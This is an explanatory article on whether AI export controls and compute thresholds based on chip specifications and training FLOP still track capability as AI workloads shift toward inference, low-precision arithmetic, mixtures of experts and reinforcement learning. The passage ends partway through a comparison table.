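# Do AI rules based on chip features still work when AI methods change?

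## What do chip-based AI rules measure, and why?

Chip-based AI rules are laws and regulations that restrict artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Each sets a numerical threshold, such as the number of calculations a processor can do per second, above which an exporter must obtain a licence or a developer must report to a regulator. The best-known examples are American. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export controls, began requiring licences for sales of powerful AI chips to China, and it has revised the limits repeatedly since. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS is concerned about Chinese use of advanced computing for military planning, weapons design and the surveillance of minorities. The rules use technical measures such as processing speed because a chip's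 specifications don't show what it will be used for.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and running one mostly means multiplying those parameters by other numbers and adding up the results. An AI chip is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units that do this work at the same time. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw images in computer games. Nvidia's H200, a GPU for data centres, is a good example because it appears by name in American rules.

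Four features largely determine what such a chip is good for. The first is arithmetic speed. The H200 can do about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The second is memory capacity, which limits how much of a model fits on the chip. NVIDIA lists 141 gigabytes for the H200, enough for some 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. The third is memory bandwidth, the rate at which parameters can move from memory to the arithmetic units, which is 4.8 terabytes per second on the H200. Reading the whole memory once takes about 29 milliseconds, long enough for the arithmetic units to do 29 trillion operations. How much of that time they are in use depends on the task.

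Interconnect bandwidth, the last of the four, is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because the largest models need many chips at once, and those chips must keep passing partial results to one another. Nvidia gives 900 gigabytes per second for the H200's main link, counting traffic in both directions, while SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives 450 because it counts only one. A rule that limits interconnect bandwidth therefore has to specify whether it counts one direction or both.

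Developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, a program processes an enormous body of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when someone types a question and the model computes a reply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, while a single inference took about 3 × 10^11, a trillion times fewer. But a company trains a model once or a few times and may then serve hundreds of millions of people with it, so inference can take more operations in total than training.

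The same paper compares the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, each one an arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part), to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's rate, in FLOP per second, to the car's speed. One H200 running at its top rate would need nearly ten years to do the calculations used to train GPT-3. A thousand of them could do it in three and a half days if they all stayed at their top rate, which never happens in practice.

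### Total processing performance

American export rules reduce arithmetic speed to a single score, total processing performance (TPP). The legal text in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, defines it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula starts with a 2. At 16 bits, the H200 does 494.75 trillion steps per second, or 989.5 trillion operations. Multiplying 989.5 by the bit length of 16 gives 15,832.

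The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but take less work to multiply, so a chip can process more of them per second. At 8 bits, the H200 does 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate. A limit on raw operations would therefore score the same chip twice as high at 8 bits as at 16. Multiplying by the bit length removes this difference, since 1,979 × 8 is 15,832, the same score as at 16 bits. The score can still vary with bit length. At 64 bits, a precision common in scientific simulation, the H200 does 67 trillion operations per second, and 67 × 64 is only 4,288. When the scores differ, the highest one counts.

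In 2022, BIS used a similar product of bits and operations, but exporters complained that "operation" was undefined. BIS acknowledged the ambiguity and introduced TPP a year later, with criteria that engineers can apply without guessing.

A buyer can get around a limit on TPP alone by ordering more chips of a smaller kind. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 8,000 and a die (piece of silicon) of 800 square millimetres. If the design is cut into quarters, each quarter has a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 200 square millimetres. Each is below a TPP limit of 4,800, yet four of them do the work of the original. The ratio of TPP to area is still 10. The rules call this ratio performance density, and calculate it by dividing TPP by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies with the raised, "non-planar" transistors of modern factories count towards the area, and separate memory stacks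 do not.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes performance density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. Better designs and better factories fit more arithmetic into each square millimetre, which usually also saves electricity and lowers the cost of training. BIS could have lowered the TPP limit to catch small chips, but CSET points out that this would also have caught gaming cards and old data-centre chips already out of production. With density as a second test, the rule can separate small modern chips from big old ones. Under the 2023 limits, our imaginary quarter-chip with a score of 2,000 and a density of 10 needed a licence for export to China. An older data-centre chip with the same score and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5 and did not need one.

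Exporters also cannot avoid the rules by combining small chips. They must calculate the score for the most integrated product, up to a whole circuit board, so several modest chips on one board count as one strong chip.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

A limit can apply to the single chip, to a group of chips, or to the calculation that went into a model.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the current American chip threshold for China. Officials consider an export case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and otherwise presume refusal. The H200 meets both conditions, but it meets the first only because the legal definition of TPP counts "dense" calculations, in which the chip skips nothing. Nvidia's data sheet advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16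 bits, which assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications because the model contains zeros in a regular pattern. That figure would give the H200 a TPP of 31,664, well above the limit.

The newest example of a cluster threshold dates from November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre, or several linked ones, providing more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Twelve million TPP is the combined score of about 758 H200s.

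The standard example of a training-compute threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times the compute used to train GPT-3.

Chip and cluster thresholds limit computing speed, while the European threshold limits total computation. On paper, multiplying speed by running time gives the total. A cluster at the American limit, running continuously at its full 16-bit rate, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about five months. A slower cluster could reach the same total by running longer.

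### Why regulators settle for a stand-in

Before a government approves a chip export, it wants to know whether the buyer will use the chip to do something dangerous. BIS addresses this directly with end-use controls, which restrict exports based on their intended use. But the intended use is hard to establish and easy to lie about. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion," China deliberately shares technology between companies and the armed forces, and BIS wrote that this had made it much harder to identify sales that would serve only civil purposes.

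A chip exporter can't rely on testing for dangerous capabilities, because those capabilities belong to a model that may not exist when the chip ships. Even once the model exists, tests can miss some of them. Pistillo and colleagues note that abilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers scale models up, and may go undetected in a general-purpose model.

A specification has none of these problems. TPP is legally defined as the highest value the manufacturer claims in its brochure, so a customs lawyer can work it out without testing the chip. A laboratory can also check it. For sales to China under the January 2026 policy, BIS requires an independent American lab to confirm TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity before export, and the lab may test a sample from each batch. Everyone knows the number before the sale. Training compute shares most of these advantages.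 Developers can estimate it before they start and outsiders can verify it afterwards, which is a large part of why Pistillo and colleagues favour it.

Foundries, which make chips to customers' designs, cannot easily determine a chip's TPP because, CSET reports, they lack the technology to screen design files for it. BIS therefore gave them a cruder warning sign in 2023, using transistor count as a proxy for TPP, which is itself a proxy. Foundries must investigate any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside the processor).

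These rules assume that a developer with a higher-scoring chip can build or run more advanced AI than the same developer could with a lower-scoring one. The score need not be exact, but it has to rank chips near the threshold in roughly the right order, and keep doing so as AI methods change. The similar assumption about training compute has decent support, since models have tended to improve as developers used more computation to train them. Even so, Pistillo and colleagues want a training compute threshold to serve only as a filter for deciding which models get closer scrutiny. Chip thresholds carry more weight. When officials presume refusal above a threshold, they rely mostly on the score, so a misleading score does more harm.

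The link to a dangerous model is also less direct for chips. TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak performance, but whether a buyer can build a dangerous model depends on the speed the chip reaches on real work, the number of chips the buyer can connect, and the skill of the people using them.

### Missing too much and catching too much

A proxy can fail by under-inclusion, when it misses something that matters. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of biological design tools, specialised models that take little compute to train but might still help someone create a dangerous pathogen. No plausible training-compute threshold for general-purpose models would cover them. The classic example with chips is a product designed to fall just under the limit, such as those Nvidia made for China after 2022 by slowing the links between chips.

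The opposite failure is over-inclusion, where a rule covers chips it was not aimed at, such as gaming cards. A top gaming card does the same kind of arithmetic as a data-centre chip, so it has a high TPP whatever its owner uses it for. BIS therefore made the rule depend partly on whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. If not, the chip is not controlled below a TPP of 4,800 and faces lighter rules above it. Under the 2023 version, Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card needed an expedited licence for China and no licence for most other countries. This adds a test of purpose to a rule that otherwise avoids one, and purpose is harder to establish objectively than speed.

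BIS probably never meant to control general-purpose processors, or CPUs. Every ordinary computer has one, and in an AI system a CPU typically directs the work of four or more AI chips. BIS's list of covered chips names GPUs and several other specialised processors but not CPUs. However, the rules cover any chip that meets the performance test. CSET reviewed more than 900 AI chip products and found that 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to need an expedited licence for China, while three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full one.

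These processors had crossed the threshold because their designers were adding units that multiply matrices, the core operation of AI. Sending data from a CPU to a separate AI chip takes time, which matters when a user is waiting for a reply, and makes the software harder to write. A CPU that can do some of the AI work itself avoids both problems.

Calculating a CPU's TPP is also difficult because makers rarely publish the figure it requires. CSET multiplied the operations each core can do per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. By this method, an imaginary processor with 64 cores, each doing 2,048 eight-bit operations per cycle, has a TPP of about 3,146 at 3 billion cycles per second and about 2,097 at 2 billion. Many CPUs have both a normal clock speed and a higher "boost" speed, and BIS had not said which to use, even though one of its limits, 2,400, falls between those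 two results. Both results also assume that memory never slows the processor, which is optimistic for a CPU because very few have high-bandwidth memory.

For training, covering these CPUs is more or less a drafting error, because CSET knew of no one using them mainly to train new models. But Alibaba Cloud was advertising Intel's Xeons as an alternative to dedicated AI chips for inference, or serving models to users, and the South Korean company Naver was moving some AI applications from Nvidia GPUs to Xeons. If the aim is to limit how much AI China can run as well as what it can train, the rule should cover some of these processors. CSET expected that an exemption would give China more chips for inference and free its scarce AI chips for developing new models. Controlling CPUs could also reduce Intel's revenue, 27 per cent of which came from China in 2023, because customers there could turn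 to domestic processors. The control might not restrict sales for long, since Intel or AMD could switch off the matrix units and sell the same processor below the rule's threshold.

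## Why does the chip feature that matters depend on the AI workload?

A chip can only calculate with numbers that have reached its arithmetic units from memory. When a task does many calculations on each number it fetches, the arithmetic units limit its speed, and a chip with a higher TPP finishes sooner. When a task does only a few, those units sit idle most of the time, so a higher TPP makes little difference. A language model does both kinds of work, usually within a single reply.

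### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model, a simple calculation, to find out which part of a chip holds a task back. It starts from the task's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Multiplying the intensity by the memory bandwidth gives the fastest rate at which memory can keep the arithmetic units supplied. The chip can't exceed that rate, and it can't exceed its own peak either:

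attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, this limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat, like the outline of a roof. The corner is called the ridge point, and the intensity there equals peak arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth. Tasks to the left of it are memory-bound and tasks to the right are compute-bound.

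Nvidia's H100, the predecessor of the H200, has the same arithmetic speed, about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia lists its memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second, so its ridge point is about 295 operations per byte. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers from Google DeepMind, gives the example of multiplying two long lists of 16-bit numbers item by item and adding up the results, which takes half an operation per byte. An H100 fetching the lists from its main memory could do at most 1.7 trillion of these operations per second, under 0.2 per cent of its peak.

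For a given number format, the intensity of the main work in a language model depends mostly on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the chip can process at once. Suppose a chip puts B tokens through a layer of the model together. It fetches each parameter once and uses it in one multiplication and one addition per token, so it performs 2B operations per parameter. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so the intensity is about B operations per byte. With 8-bit parameters, it is about 2B. This estimate leaves out the tokens' own data, which is small as long as B is much smaller than the dimensions of the layer.

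### Prefill, decode and pre-training

A language model answers a question in two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. A prompt of a few thousand tokens gives an intensity in the thousands, well above the H100's ridge point, so prefill is compute-bound.

In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. With a single user, B is 1, and the chip has to fetch the entire model from memory for each token. With 8-bit parameters, the intensity is 2 operations per byte, which limits an H100 to 6.7 trillion operations per second, or 0.7 per cent of its peak.

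Pre-training resembles prefill because the text already exists, so the chip can work on all of it in parallel. In the textbook's example, 128 chips train on 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens at a time. Each chip handles about 16,000 tokens, more than fifty times the H100's ridge point. But the links between chips have their own roofline. When two chips share a matrix multiplication, they must exchange partial results, which takes longer than the arithmetic if the link is slow and the matrices are small.

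### One model on two chips

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay below the American limits of 2023. It cut the arithmetic speed severely and left the memory alone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, describe how they run models on H20s at the Chinese company Ant Group, and give its specifications:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
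| TPP | about 15,830 | 2,368 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Ridge point at 16 bits (operations per byte) | 295 | 37 |

The H20's TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's, but the H20 can generate text for a single user about a fifth faster. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes, which fits on either chip. To produce each token for one user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes from memory, which takes 20.9 milliseconds on the H100 and 17.5 on the H20. The H100 therefore produces about 48 tokens per second and the H20 about 57. The arithmetic for each token, done at 16 bits, would take the H20 less than one millisecond, so its lower arithmetic speed doesn't slow it down here.

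Processing a 4,000-token prompt requires 560 trillion operations (two per parameter per token). At peak speed, the H100 takes 0.57 seconds and the H20 takes 3.8 seconds, 6.7 times as long.

The length of a reply determines which chip finishes it first. The H20 starts 3.2 seconds behind the H100 but gains about 3.5 milliseconds with each token, so the H100 finishes first only if the reply is shorter than roughly 930 tokens. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers finishes sooner on the H20.

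The H20 has no such advantage in pre-training. Patel and Singh (2026) estimate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that training the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At peak speed, a thousand H100s would take 74 days to do that much computation, and a thousand H20s would take about 16 months.

Published comparisons of Nvidia's H20 and H100 chips seem to contradict each other because they describe different workloads. Before the H20 went on sale, SemiAnalysis wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. Somala, who argues for tighter controls in *Ban the H20*, gives the same advantage for small batches. Tom's Hardware reported that the H20 was 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI workloads. The higher figure is the ratio of the two chips' peak speeds, so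 it applies to compute-bound work such as prefill.

Memory can also change without changing TPP. The H100 and H200 have the same processor die but different memory, according to IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank). With the H200's memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, our model would take 14.6 milliseconds per token, a 43 per cent gain in speed over the H100 that TPP does not reflect.

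All these times are best cases, because they assume that the chip reads and calculates at the same time without delays and that it runs at its advertised speed. According to the textbook, H100s usually reach 80 to 85 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed. The prefill figure also leaves out the arithmetic of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the prompt.

The example also relies on the model fitting in a single chip's memory. At 16 bits, the same model would take up 140 gigabytes and need at least two chips of either type, and the link between them would start to matter. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI processors and found that holding a 70-billion-parameter model took from 2 to 576 of them, depending on the design. The best processor changed with batch size, text length and model size.

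### Serving many users at once

A company serving thousands of people groups their requests into batches during decode, so the chip fetches each parameter once per batch and uses it for every user in the batch. With 8-bit storage and 16-bit arithmetic, a batch of B users has an intensity of 2B for this part of the work, which becomes compute-bound at about 19 users on the H20 and 148 on the H100.

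Batching doesn't raise the intensity of attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The chip keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Each user has a separate cache, and the chip reads all of it for every new token, so adding users increases calculations and bytes read in equal proportion. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* puts the intensity of standard attention at about one operation per byte, whatever the batch size.

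Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model is 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000. Next to our 70-gigabyte model, an H100 has room for only seven users with 4,000 tokens each. Larger batches need more chips, so take a server with eight H100s and another with eight H20s. The textbook gives a formula for the time to produce one token for every user:

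time = (users × cache size ÷ bandwidth) + the larger of (2 × users × parameters ÷ arithmetic speed) and (model size ÷ bandwidth)

If each server works like one chip with eight times the speed, the totals are as follows.

| Users | Tokens stored per user | Eight H100s (tokens/s) | Eight H20s (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 376 | 449 |
| 32 | 4,000 | 7,660 | 6,280 |
| 256 | 4,000 | 15,000 | 6,280 |
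| 32 | 32,000 | 2,120 | 2,240 |

The H20s stay ahead up to about 23 users. Beyond that, their arithmetic units are saturated and more users add no throughput, while the H100s' throughput keeps rising. At 256 users the H100s are only 2.4 times as fast, well below their 6.7-fold advantage in TPP, because they spend nearly three-quarters of their time reading caches. With longer conversations, the H20s move ahead again.

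Real servers fall short of these totals because their chips have to wait for one another. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia, calculated that the extra memory bandwidth is wasted unless each wait lasts only about a millionth of a second. They also found that in a batch of 32, intensity is about 42 operations per byte for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 90 for DeepSeek-V3, both far below the H100's ridge point. The H20's ridge point at 8 bits is 74, so on that chip the same batch could be memory-bound with Llama 3 and compute-bound with DeepSeek-V3.

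Zhang and colleagues observed this change on real H20s using speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks the guesses in one pass. Checking takes extra arithmetic but hardly any extra memory traffic. With one request per chip, longer guesses raised output from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 requests per chip, they lowered it from 675 to 554, because the arithmetic units no longer had spare capacity to check wrong guesses.

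### Shorter numbers

Storing parameters in fewer bits means fewer bytes to fetch. At 4 bits, our model would occupy 35 gigabytes, and a lone user would get tokens from either chip twice as fast as at 8 bits. Prefill speeds up only if the chip also has arithmetic units for the shorter format. Both the H100 and the H20 do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, but neither has units for 4-bit numbers.

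Switching from 16 to 8 bits leaves the H20's TPP at 2,368, because the score weights operations by bit length. If the model works equally well at 8 bits, the chip's owner can do twice as much AI work at the same TPP. A TPP limit therefore becomes looser as developers learn to use shorter numbers.

Recent practice suggests the loss of quality can be very small. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) describes a test on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which do have 4-bit units. The engineers switched attention from 16 to 8 bits and most other work from 8 to 4. Prefill became 42 per cent faster and decode 47 per cent faster, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

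Chips without 4-bit arithmetic units can still benefit from storing models at 4 bits. In LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), engineers stored much of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits on H20s and calculated at 8. They compared a later version of the H20, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, with Nvidia's B300. In the formats each chip was using, the B300 had 45.6 times the peak arithmetic speed, or about 23 times when weighted by bit length, as TPP does. But it had only 1.67 times the memory bandwidth, and for a single user it produced 1.42 times as many tokens per second (384 against 271). The engineers had tuned the H20 system heavily and used the B300 result as a reference, so equal effort on both might widen the gap, though probably not to anywhere near 23 times.

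### Changes in model design

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide much of their network into separate blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256 experts in each layer and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. This takes about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic that using all the parameters would.

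All the experts must still fit in memory, because the next token may need any of them. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 gigabytes. A server with eight H20s can hold it in its 768 gigabytes of memory, but a server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes.

Mixtures of experts also make batching harder. When a batch of 256 tokens spreads evenly over the experts, the chip fetches each expert's parameters to process only eight tokens. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) shows that a batch must be 32 times larger than usual to make DeepSeek-R1's experts compute-bound. On Nvidia's B200, which has a ridge point of 281, that means about 9,000 requests at once. Ordinary KV caches would fill the memory long before a batch reached that size.

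DeepSeek addressed this by compressing the cache. In standard attention, dozens of parallel units, called heads, each keep their own record of every earlier token. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention instead stores one short summary per token, which all the heads share. GPT-3 needs 4.5 megabytes of cache per token, while DeepSeek-R1 needs 68.6 kilobytes. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* calculates that, at 8,192 tokens per user, 32 B200s could hold the caches of 7,360 DeepSeek-R1 users but only 124 GPT-3 users, even though GPT-3 is a much smaller model.

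The compression also raises the arithmetic intensity, because DeepSeek reorders the multiplications so that the chip works on the summaries directly. If the chip first expanded each summary back into separate records, it would move as much data as before. With the reordering, all 128 heads use the same bytes, and the intensity of attention during decode rises from about 1 to about 100. Software that fetches each summary once and uses it for two successive steps brings this to about 200. Most of these results come from a simulation of B200s, and the researchers checked the simulation against measurements on H100s.

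These figures reverse the earlier comparison between the H100 and H20. An intensity of 100 to 200 is well above the H20's ridge point of 37, so the H20's arithmetic units now limit attention as well. The H100 is still slightly memory-bound at that intensity, but by the roofline formula it would compute attention 2.3 to 4.5 times as fast as the H20, whereas it was slower with standard attention. Somala agrees that compressed attention favours chips with strong arithmetic, but expects very long texts to remain memory-bound. The calculation in *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* gives less support for that exception, since the intensity hardly changes with length once a text is long.

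Together, the two changes make a third chip feature more important: interconnect bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips. A large mixture of experts spreads its experts over many chips, and every token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts and back. With 128 requests per chip, this exchange takes about 18 microseconds over Nvidia's fast links and 152 over a conventional data-centre network. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* concludes that interconnect bandwidth, along with the uneven popularity of experts, now limits these models more than memory bandwidth does. The H20 is well equipped for this, with links more than twice as fast as those of the H800, an earlier chip for China whose links Nvidia had slowed down.

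### Reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to refine a model after pre-training. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. *CTRL* (2026), a proposal for running the whole process on shared chips, describes it as two workloads that stress the hardware differently. Generating the attempts is inference. It consists mostly of decode and depends mainly on memory bandwidth, according to *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026). Updating the model is training, which depends on arithmetic speed and communication between chips.

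If the eight-chip servers described earlier generate a million tokens, with 256 attempts running at once and 4,000 tokens stored for each, generation takes 67 seconds on the H100s and 159 seconds on the H20s. The update needs about three times as many operations per token, but the H100s finish it in only 53 seconds because the update can process all the tokens in parallel. The H20s need 355 seconds. Over the full cycle, the H20s take 4.3 times as long as the H100s, which is between their slowdowns for decode and for training. This estimate ignores the additional memory that training requires, which would spread the update over several servers.

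A developer can also use different chips for generating attempts and updating the model. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that recent systems increasingly do both in parallel on separate hardware, and let the update use attempts from a slightly older version of the model. In the example, one H100 server could process attempts as fast as three H20 servers generate them. Together, those four servers would process 2.4 times as many tokens as four H20 servers, so a developer with plenty of H20s would gain a lot from a few faster chips.

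*AReaL-Hex* (2025) describes a system for this kind of mixture, tested on H20s and H800s. The link between the two groups of chips carried only 1.5 gigabytes per second, so sending a new copy of our 70-gigabyte model across it would take 47 seconds, nearly as long as the update.

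## What happens to training-compute thresholds when computation moves to later stages?

The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP counts the operations used to train a model, whether an H100, an H20 or some other processor performed them, and regardless of whether memory or arithmetic limited the chips' speed. But the threshold works only if the operations it counts are the ones that make a model capable. When legislators settled on the number in 2023, nearly all of those operations went into pre-training, and the count was closely linked to capability. Developers have since moved much of their computation to reinforcement learning and to longer reasoning each time someone uses the finished model.

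### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. To build a better model, developers pre-trained a bigger one on more text, so the FLOP count rose along with the model's abilities.

OpenAI broke this pattern in late 2024 with o1, a reasoning model. Such models are trained by reinforcement learning to work productively through a long chain of written steps before they answer. Epoch AI and its co-authors compared o1 with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it from. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. The additional training probably took less than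 a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training, so including it would have raised the total counted towards a threshold by less than 10 per cent. Part of the improvement came from the longer answers, and a training threshold doesn't count the compute used to produce them.

By 2025, developers were increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. That pace could not last long, because a single tenfold increase takes reinforcement learning from one-tenth of pre-training compute to about the same amount. After that, it can grow only as fast as the developer's supply of chips, unless the developer takes chips from other uses. xAI seems to have reached this point by July 2025. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that the company used about as much compute for reinforcement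 learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4.

The shift continued in 2026. In January, Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) described AI labs as concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning while still refining pre-training. In May, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reported that the software company Cursor had disclosed that its coding model Composer 1.5 took more compute in reinforcement learning than in the pre-training of its base model. The article says the same of frontier labs in general, but the public evidence for them is much thinner because companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

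At three AI developers, final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research compute. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed this spending in stock-market filings when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares it with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. Final training runs, including post-training, accounted for 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's spending and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's. For OpenAI in 2024, the figure was 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data (training material that a model generates) and models that were never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

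Reinforcement learning also leaves arithmetic units idle, because much of it is memory-bound decoding. Denain and Wu therefore assume that it reaches a smaller fraction of a chip's peak speed than pre-training does. So a FLOP count understates the chip time a developer uses for reinforcement learning.

Adding up the FLOP from both stages also treats a FLOP as equally valuable in each, and the evidence on that is mixed. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps, using a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. xAI used roughly 10^26 FLOP on Grok 4's post-training, but Ord sees little sign that it improved the model much.

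Ord also measured the slopes on a chart that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the model's AIME score from about 33 to 66 per cent, while the same increase in compute for reasoning at the time of use raised it from about 20 to 80. On those slopes, matching the larger gain would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis, and that a better algorithm more than doubled the slope in another study. The results for R1-Zero and Grok 4 are compatible if early reinforcement learning brings out abilities that pre-training has already put in place, and later rounds add less. In that case, no fixed weight would make a FLOP of reinforcement learning comparable with a FLOP of pre-training.

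### Inference during training and after release

Extra inference can undermine a threshold or leave it largely intact, depending on when it happens. Ord calls it inference-at-deployment when a model is answering a user's request, and inference-during-training when the developer uses the answers to train a model.

Inference at deployment never enters the training total. Ord's earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

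effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is at a tenth of the European threshold. If it uses 10,000 times the normal compute on a problem, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform almost like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, even though its training total is still 10^24.

Using more computation per answer limits how widely this can be done, because a fixed number of chips can produce only a hundredth as many answers if each takes 100 times as much computation. But a person who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a few answers, and can use vastly more computation on each.

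The rule of thumb also fails beyond a certain point, because the gains from extra inference compute level off. A model of GPT-4's level might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times the compute. But developers have been raising that limit. OpenAI ran its o3 model on a puzzle benchmark with 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model at the time.

A regulator could add deployment compute to the total. Ord objects that whether a model crosses the threshold would then depend partly on how people use it. The same model could be above the limit for one customer and below it for another, and the developer would not know which when training ended.

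Inference during training is easier to regulate because it happens before release. The developer has a model work at length on many problems, keeps the best solutions and trains the next model on them. If the law counts the computation that produced those solutions, the next model's total rises and can still cross the threshold. Ord thinks this training method might simply revive pre-training, which had begun to run short of good text.

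Moving computation to later stages might also start a loop known as iterated distillation and amplification. DeepMind used one for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The starting model estimated which moves a skilled player would choose from a given position and who would win. A search procedure ran the model thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which produced better play than the model alone. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of the search, and repeated the process with the improved model. If language models can improve in the same way, their capability could rise much faster than cumulative FLOP. Outsiders might also know less about the strongest models, because a lab could keep them in-house.

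### How much training can inference replace?

The 0.7 in Ord's rule is the middle of a range. Tenfold more inference typically improves results as much as three to ten times more pre-training, and the gains often level off after a few factors of ten. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) draws on the same Epoch AI research but gives separate rates for different tasks. It measures extra inference relative to what a "compute-optimal" model uses, meaning a model whose developer split the training compute between model size and data in the best proportion. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, this baseline is about 10^11 operations.

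*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the paper during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

| Estimate | Task | Extra inference | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | General | 10 times | 3 to 10 times |
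| Pistillo and Villalobos | General | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times, then a plateau |
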